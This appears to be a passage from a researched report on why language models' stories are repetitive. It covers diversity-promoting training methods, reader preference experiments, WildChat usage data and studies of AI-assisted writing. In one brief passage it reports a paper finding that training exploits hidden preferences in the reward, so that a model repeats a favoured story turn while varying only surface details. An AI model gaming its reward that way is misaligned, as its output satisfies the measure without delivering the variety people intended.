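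Their abstract also reports a 74.6 per cent increase in "story diversity", a figure calculated from the keyword lists. Across 16 lists per title, the DivPO version used an average of 54.3 distinct words, compared with 31.1 for the ordinary DPO version, and its quality score was 6.4 per cent lower. Both versions wrote only keywords, and the original Llama model then wrote a one-paragraph story from each list. The stories based on DivPO's keywords contained 15 per cent more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their quality score was about 2 per cent lower.

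Some of the 15 per cent may come from length, since longer paragraphs contain more distinct words. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) presents a similar way of choosing pairs that controls for length. The published examples also suggest that most of the gain is in vocabulary. All four DivPO paragraphs for the title "The City of Lost Sounds" describe a city full of strange echoes or melodies, and very little happens in any of them. Two begin with the same eleven words, "In the City of Lost Sounds, the air was alive with". The keywords add starlings and a siren, but no plot. No human readers judged the results.

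Chung and colleagues found that their weighted DPO produced more varied stories than DivPO, though DivPO usually had slightly higher quality scores. But they chose DivPO's training pairs from human stories on Reddit instead of the model's own answers, and relaxed the filter when a prompt had too few stories. DivPO may do better with the hundred answers per prompt that Lanchantin and colleagues used.

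### Training on books and then rewarding variety

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, two researchers at University College London go back to the base model. Their method, DivLM, first continues the base model's training on 18 million tokens of fiction from 150 books. The resulting model has seen more literature but does not reliably follow instructions. To restore that ability, the researchers take the difference between the parameters of the ordinary assistant and those of the original base model, and add part of it back:

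new model = base model trained on the books + s × (assistant − original base model)

If s is 1, the new model regains all the changes made by post-training, including much of the sameness. If s is 0.4 or less, the model writes too poorly for the next phase to work. The researchers chose 0.6.

The second phase is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes ten stories for each of 3,000 prompts. A judge model checks whether each story follows the prompt, is complete and contains no comments to the user. A story that passes at least two of these checks can also earn a reward for variety. The judge sorts the stories into nine genres, three tones (humorous, sombre and neutral) and three styles (descriptive, action-focused and dialogue-heavy). The rewards are higher when the ten stories are spread more evenly over these categories.

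A separate reward covers the names of characters and places:

name reward = (1 − average share of the other stories that use each name)⁵

Suppose a story's only names are Elara, which three of the other nine stories also use, and Tobias, which none of them use. The average share is one sixth, so the reward is (5/6)⁵, or about 0.40. The reward would be 1 if both names were unique, but the fifth power makes it drop sharply with even a little repetition.

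The researchers then had each version of Llama 3.1 8B write ten stories for each of 100 new prompts. They also trained Llama with Chung and colleagues' weighted DPO and with DQO. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduced DQO, which rewards answers for quality and for differing from one another in meaning. The table gives the average number of genres, tones and styles in each set of ten stories.

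| Version | Quality score | Genres (of 9) | Tones (of 3) | Styles (of 3) | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 92% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.125 |
| Books only | 74% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.174 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 99% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.167 |
| DivLM (both phases) | 99% | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.226 |
| DQO | 98% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.135 |
| Weighted DPO | 53% | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.236 |

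Training on the books made the stories more varied, but the share of complete stories fell from 73 to 11 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised that share to 98 per cent and increased the variety further. On its own, reinforcement learning did little for tone or style, so the two phases work much better together. For the same prompts, DivLM's stories were still less varied in meaning than human stories, which scored 0.297. The method also raised the score of a second model, Gemma 2 9B, from 0.124 to 0.179.

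Weighted DPO matched or beat DivLM on tone and meaning but did very badly on quality, partly because only 1.7 per cent of its stories were complete. The test may have been unfair. The researchers limited stories to 700 tokens, or about 540 words, while the Reddit stories in Chung and colleagues' data average about 500 words, so many would not fit. If the limit also applied during training, few of the model's training examples may have included an ending. The model was also trained on far fewer prompts than in the original study. These conditions do not obviously explain why it followed the prompt only 83 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for DivLM.

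DivLM had another advantage because the test measured the same genres, tones, styles and names that its training had rewarded. Human ratings are therefore important. Three evaluators scored sets of five stories for 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 |
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Weighted DPO | 1.79 | 2.95 |

People in this study read the stories themselves, which may be one reason weighted DPO did so much worse than in Chung and colleagues' test with summaries. The ratings support DivLM's lead over these two methods. The evaluators did not rate the ordinary assistant's stories, so the ratings do not show how much more varied a reader would find DivLM's. The study also left out DivPO.

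### Variety of plot, endings and suspense

A model mostly gains the kind of variety that its training rewards. The DivLM researchers tested this by replacing their reward for variety in genre, tone, style and names with one for distance between embeddings. The stories differed in meaning as much as before (0.230), but their range of tones and styles was almost the same as the ordinary assistant's. DivPO, which favoured rare words or improbable answers, produced more names and a larger vocabulary. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) describes an earlier method for increasing variety of genre, which compares groups of answers instead of single ones.

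The evidence for more varied plots is strongest for weighted DPO, because its judges read plot summaries. For a prompt about a teleporter that carries a risk of demonic possession, three of GPT-4o's four stories end with a traveller sensing that something has come back inside them. One story from the model trained with weighted DPO ends with a vow of revenge, and another ends with a husband who gives up persuading his wife to try the machine and changes the subject to blackberry bread. But these are a few published examples, and the difference from ordinary DPO was much smaller than the difference from GPT-4o.

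DivLM could earn its full reward without varying its plots much. A humorous space adventure and a sombre romance count as different in genre and tone even if both are about two estranged sisters who make up in the last scene.

Methods that look successful by the usual measures can leave such patterns in place. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines emotional arcs and types of opening, and finds that both still collapse in a model trained with methods meant to preserve variety. Its preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies hidden preferences in the reward. For example, if stories with a hopeful turn score slightly higher, a model could keep using that turn while varying the words, names and settings. The paper also comes closest to testing endings, since an emotional arc includes how a story ends.

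Chung and colleagues, Lanchantin and colleagues and the DivLM researchers did not test for suspense or count types of ending. DivLM's reward could make endings neater, because its completeness check requires a clear beginning, development and resolution. This discourages stories that break off mid-scene, but it may also discourage stories that deliberately leave a question open. Someone could check this by running the 100-Endings test on stories written before and after the training. There is currently better evidence for planning scenes in advance as a way to make endings harder to guess.

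*Creative Preference Optimization* rewards surprise, along with novelty, diversity and quality, and its models gave more surprising answers than GPT-4o. But the training data came from more than 30 psychological tests of creativity, and surprising answers to such tests are weak evidence that a model can make readers worry about what happens to a character.

### Leaving the writing model alone

Each time training rewards an original story, it makes the model more likely to write that story again, a problem that Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) call the creative paradox in *Creative Priming*. They leave the writing model unchanged and train a second model to write short guidance for each prompt. They reward the second model when its guidance leads to good answers that differ from one another and from the writing model's usual ones.

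They tested the guidance on NoveltyBench, a set of requests with many acceptable answers. Of 64 answers per request, an average of 22.8 were novel, good and different from one another. Two methods that trained the writing model directly, one of them adapted from Chung and colleagues' weighted DPO, produced an average of 16.4 and 7.6 such answers. More training of this kind did not close the gap and sometimes made the results worse. The guidance also worked with four commercial models that it had not been trained with, which gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers. Developers could therefore use it with models whose parameters they cannot change. NoveltyBench does not specifically test fiction, so the gain for full stories may be different.

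*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) changes the writing model itself, but only part of each answer is meant to be unusual. The model learns to insert a marker where a creative passage should begin, and then writes more like a base model. Unlike conformative decoding, this does not require a second model. Its stories were at least as varied as those from methods that use several models, with no loss of quality. Human annotators rated its text more creative than the ordinary assistant's in 70.3 per cent of cases.

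### Use by AI companies

Of these methods, DivPO is the most clearly linked to a leading AI company, since all seven of its researchers worked at Meta. They write that a state-of-the-art model asked repeatedly for a story with the same title produces "remarkably similar characters, events, and style". But they tested DivPO only on an 8-billion-parameter model and do not report using it in a model that Meta released. Chung and most of the other researchers behind weighted DPO worked at Midjourney, which is best known for generating images.

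Companies have a reason to want more variety even if few customers complain about repeated stories. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that repetitive answers can make the next model worse if developers train it on them. The lighthouse stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected show that any efforts companies had made by spring 2026 had not solved the problem in their smaller models.

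## What readers prefer, and what happens when people write with a model

A plot that a model has generated many times is still new to someone who has never read it. Even frequent readers may not mind familiar plots. Romance readers expect the couple to end up together, and many buy the next book because they want the same kind of ending.

This defence doesn't cover flatness within a story, because a flat story is dull even to someone who has read nothing else by the model. So it matters whether people who read only one or two of a model's stories like them less than human ones. In several recent experiments, ordinary readers liked the models' stories more.

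### Ratings with true and false labels

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran one widely reported experiment, which Cambridge University Press published in August 2026 as *Bot or not*. The "new study" in Marketplace's December programme *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) is the same experiment, so the two sources do not count as separate evidence.

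The first experiment had 1,682 participants in the published version and 1,498 in a preprint. Each participant read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The researchers told some participants that a person had written their story and others that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had actually written it. Participants then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was.

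ChatGPT's stories scored 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Participants also gave higher ratings when they believed that a person had written the story. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to ChatGPT's stories falsely labelled as human-written. Dolan's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) describes another study in which an AI label lowered ratings, an effect that proved very hard to remove. People who say they dislike machine fiction may therefore be reacting partly to the label.

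In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at guessing where each came from. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

The first experiment had many readers but very few stories. If one of the three human stories was weak, 1,682 readers could measure that weakness precisely without showing anything about other human stories. The earlier comparison of ChatGPT with German students used far more stories, and readers felt slightly less drawn into ChatGPT's stories. *Bot or not* is good evidence that some model stories please readers as much as some human ones, but the 6 and 8 per cent figures may not apply to fiction in general.

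### Models trained on one author's books

Trained writers and general readers can disagree sharply about the same text. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to compete with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Writers and models received the same instructions to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood, Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The instructions included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

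For their second method, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt. They then trained each author's copy to reproduce the excerpts from these descriptions. The training data excluded the original passages that the writing tasks were based on.

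The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the model's passage over the human one. The shares for the prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

| Judges and question | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
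|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, the trained writers clearly preferred human prose, while the general readers slightly preferred the models'. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model's.

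These preferences are smaller than the paper's wording suggests. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained writers' first verdict as a six- to eight-fold preference for human text. But their odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ordinary odds. Someone who picks the human passage 73 per cent of the time favours it by a little under 3 to 1, and squaring that gives between 7 and 8 to 1.

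*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives different figures for what appears to be the same experiment, this time with 131 lay judges. It reports that experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and the model's in 62 per cent afterwards. These figures are consistent with 124 of the 150 pairs in the first condition and 56 of the 90 in the second. They are probably based on the majority of three expert votes on each pair, which would make them more lopsided than the individual votes.

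Part of the change seems to come from removing the models' usual style. An AI detector identified 97 per cent of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more strongly the detector flagged a passage, the less likely the trained writers were to choose it. The density of clichés explained about a sixth of that effect. General readers showed no such aversion. In explaining their choices, general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and imagery.

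The general readers also barely agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted models' writing (0.08, where 0 is chance), while the trained writers agreed more (0.41). The general readers' 57 per cent is therefore a slight lean among people with very different tastes. Similarly, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages in a *New York Times* quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Model judges of fiction have also favoured models' stories, so their preference here is closer to the general reader's than to the expert's.

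The table's two columns are not a perfect before-and-after comparison, because the first covers 50 authors and three models, while the second covers 30 authors and GPT-4o alone, with only one model passage per author. For those 30 authors, the share of readers who thought the model's passage was better written rose by a median of 13 percentage points, but about seven in eight of the judges were general readers.

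The result also applies only to prose, because the researchers decided what would happen in each passage. A 450-word excerpt with its events set in advance cannot show whether the model would invent a good plot, keep an ending in doubt or tell a different story next time. Thirty models, each trained on a different author, would presumably write in thirty styles, whereas the tuned OLMo continued three very different collections of stories in much the same prose. But a hundred stories from any one of the thirty models could still share a plot.

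Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after revealing which passages were AI-written. Some were upset that they had chosen the AI's work. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to see the value of writing in the process and intention behind it rather than in the quality of the text.

### Why pleasing prose may still be poor

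Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, also make intention central to their argument. They try to explain how people can enjoy models' stories and still find them hollow, using three criteria for kitsch from the philosopher Tomas Kulka. Kitsch depicts something, such as children playing on grass, that reliably triggers a stock emotion. The depiction is competent and conventional, so the audience recognises the subject at once. It adds nothing to what the audience already associated with the subject.

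Klinge and colleagues argue that training pushes models towards all three. A model trained to predict the next token learns the most common phrasings and emotions. RLHF then rewards answers that people like, which gives the text mass appeal. They add that a model has no inner life and no intention to communicate, so its stories cannot offer readers the writer's own view of the subject.

They tested part of this with ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash-fiction competition, chosen so that some were kitschier than others. GPT-4o reduced each story to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story from that premise alone. In one of the originals, Tom sits drinking on a park bench. He remembers shouting Bella's name in a playground while drunk, and still doesn't know where she is. GPT-4o's premise for it was "A parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss", caused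 by negligence and substance abuse. In the new version, Sam sits in the dark with a whiskey bottle and his dead daughter's stuffed lion. The story explains that a car killed her while he lay in a stupor, and ends with the thought that "maybe, just maybe, he could honor her memory" by changing.

In a pilot study, 60 people picked the kitschier story in each pair, and they split almost evenly. They meant different things by "kitschy". In the main study, 101 people first chose one of four definitions and then applied it.

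| Definition of kitsch | Participants | Votes calling GPT-4o's story kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and instantly accessible | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Quirky, for a niche taste | 27 | 42.2% |

The first two definitions are close to Kulka's, and people who chose them usually found GPT-4o's stories kitschier. The other participants, about half of the total, more often called the human stories kitschier. People tended to enjoy GPT-4o's stories more whichever definition they chose, and those stories received 67 per cent of all votes on enjoyment. People who defined kitsch as easy reading had an 80 per cent chance of enjoying GPT-4o's story more when they thought it the kitschier of the two, and a 52 per cent chance when they did not.

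The experiment shows that readers can prefer a story and also find it sentimental, so a study of whether models write good literature has to measure more than enjoyment. The experiment is weaker evidence that training makes kitsch unavoidable. A premise that contains the words "heartbreaking" and "tragic" invites a sentimental story, and the human writers did not work from the same premises. All ten model stories also came from GPT-4o, now an old model.

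The fine-tuned models are a problem for the argument that next-token prediction necessarily produces conventional prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained them to predict text, but used text from one distinctive author, and trained writers preferred the result to work by their peers. Whether a model's prose is conventional evidently depends on what it learns to predict. The passages may still count as kitsch under Kulka's criteria, because they borrow a style that someone else invented.

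The argument from intention is different because no change to the text could answer it. If a story needs a human intention behind it to have artistic value, even a perfect copy of a great story would lack that value if a model happened to produce it. Readers who care about this have a good reason to want accurate labels of authorship, but the argument does not help explain why one model's story is flatter than another's.

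### What people ask for when they want a story

Unlike participants in experiments, chatbot users choose what they read. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, examined 573,453 English-language ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, which also supplied many of OLMo's training stories. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model classified each conversation, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

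About 34 per cent of the WildChat conversations included a request for fiction, counting role-play and "what if" questions about existing characters. About half of those requests were for fan fiction, and more than a quarter were sexually explicit. But two per cent of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80 per cent of the fiction conversations, and when the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1 per cent. WildChat's users also reached ChatGPT through a free website that required no account, so they may not be typical.

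*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) uses a larger release of WildChat and puts story generation at 10.8 per cent of classified prompts. This is lower than 34 per cent partly because it counts prompts instead of conversations, and stories instead of all fiction. By either count, people often ask chatbots for stories, though a third of conversations is not necessarily a third of users.

Gupta and colleagues measured how often a user's opening prompts repeated or nearly repeated that user's other prompts. They found that the heaviest users often resubmitted nearly the same request.

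| Users with at least two fiction conversations | Repetitive prompts |
|---|---|
| All | 42% |
| The most active 2 per cent | 69% |
| The ten most active | 85% |

The most active user started a scene set in the world of the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* thousands of times over several months. In most versions, a schoolgirl called Natsuki unexpectedly goes into labour, and the prompt breaks off mid-sentence so that ChatGPT has to continue. Gupta and colleagues call such people infinite story demanders, and they call users who work on one idea for a while before moving to another story cyclers. One story cycler asked for dozens of versions of a story in which Meredith Lexington, a news editor, travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage. In some versions her scarf is magical, and in one follow-up she has a son.

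Gupta and colleagues conclude that researchers who mark stories down for predictability may be applying the wrong standard. Many users ask for familiar genres and happy endings, and in erotica or fan fiction they may want a predictable story. The typical opening prompt for fiction was about 100 words long, far more detailed than the "Write a story" prompt that produced so many stories about lighthouse keepers. When a user supplies the heroine's name, job and home town, the model doesn't fill in those details with defaults such as the name Elara.

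This argument applies strongly to predictable plots but less to sameness across stories. Someone who sends the same opening a thousand times keeps the premise fixed and lets the model vary the rest. If every run ended the same way, they would have little reason to try again. Gupta and colleagues think much of the pleasure lies in the endless small variations, but accept that some users may repeat a prompt because they are dissatisfied with the answer. The heaviest users may therefore suffer most from a repetitive model, because they read hundreds of its stories.

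### Better stories that are more alike

When people write with a model's help, patterns from its writing can enter stories they regard as their own. The standard experiment on this, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), had 293 people each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Most of those who could ask for ideas did.

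Another 600 people then rated six stories each. They did not know at first that some of the writers had access to a model.

| Compared with writing alone | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" here means roughly how publishable a story is, including whether it suits its readers and could be developed into a book. Stories by writers with access to ideas were also more enjoyable and more likely to have a plot twist.

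The gains went mainly to less creative writers. Before they started, all the writers took a creativity test that asked them to name ten words as different from one another as possible. Among those who scored lowest, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7 per cent and enjoyment by up to 22.6 per cent, which brought their stories level with those of the most creative writers. The most creative writers gained almost nothing, although they asked for ideas about as often as everyone else.

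The increase in similarity is small on a scale of 100, but embeddings of short stories for the same audience are all fairly close together. Among people who wrote alone, the scores covered a range of only 8.1 points, so the increases amount to 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of that range. However, the range depends on its two most extreme stories, and this comparison doesn't show whether a reader would notice the difference. The similarity seems to come from writers anchoring on GPT-4's suggestions, since those with access to its ideas wrote stories about 5 per cent closer to them than people who wrote alone did.

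Five ideas did not clearly produce more variety than one, perhaps because all five came from the same model.

### The current estimate

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who did creative work with AI. They found that using AI made the work more alike, by a small but statistically significant amount. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations and reports that publication bias, journals' preference for positive results, does not explain it. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random score for AI-assisted work would show more sameness than a random score for unassisted work about 59 per cent of the time.

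De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small but significant loss of variety outside the laboratory, according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. They compare it to fixation, in which seeing an example limits the ideas a person has afterwards. A human example usually limits only those who happen to see it, but a chatbot can give millions of people similar examples at the same time.

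These studies cover creative work in general, so the 0.334 estimate is not specific to fiction. It also applies to people working with a model, who can reject or rewrite its suggestions. Stories a model writes alone could be much more alike.

### How every writer can gain while the pool narrows

Assisted stories can be both more novel and more alike because novelty and similarity were measured differently. Doshi and Hauser's readers judged the novelty of one story at a time, presumably against the stories they already knew, so an idea could be new to a reader even if the model had given something similar to forty other writers. The similarity score compares each story with the rest of its group, which no reader saw in full.

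Suppose 100 people each write a story. Alone, they come up with 100 different premises, and readers give the stories an average of 5 out of 10. A model then offers all of them the same idea, about a lighthouse whose lamp shows the future, and stories that use it average 7. If 60 people accept, the overall average rises to 6.2 and no story gets worse. But two stories picked at random now share a premise about 36 per cent of the time.

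A writer who cares about variety can do little about this alone. If one of the 60 had refused the idea, that writer's story would have scored 2 points lower, and the chance of a shared premise would have fallen only from 36 to 35 per cent. Doshi and Hauser therefore say the situation resembles a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), they and their colleagues describe the same pattern in later research, including work on caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

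The real effects are much smaller than in this example, and a less varied pool of stories can still contain more worth reading, as it can when tuning makes more of a model's outputs usable. The loss is clearer with the most creative writers, who gained little from GPT-4's ideas. If the ideas also made their stories more like everyone else's, readers got less variety and little in return.

The dilemma also depends on readers not comparing the stories. In the example, the reader who rates the lighthouse story 7 has not just read another one. An editor who reads all 100 entries will be tired of lighthouses long before the sixtieth lighthouse story, which will give the writer who refused the idea an advantage. Magazines, competitions and classrooms could therefore correct some of the sameness, but a private chat with one reader puts no such pressure on writers to differ.

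Book sales might also provide some evidence that readers avoid familiar stories. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold less than those by human authors. Buyers may have grown tired of the style. But authors who publish AI-written books may also spend less time on editing and promotion, so the lower sales do not show that familiarity was the reason.
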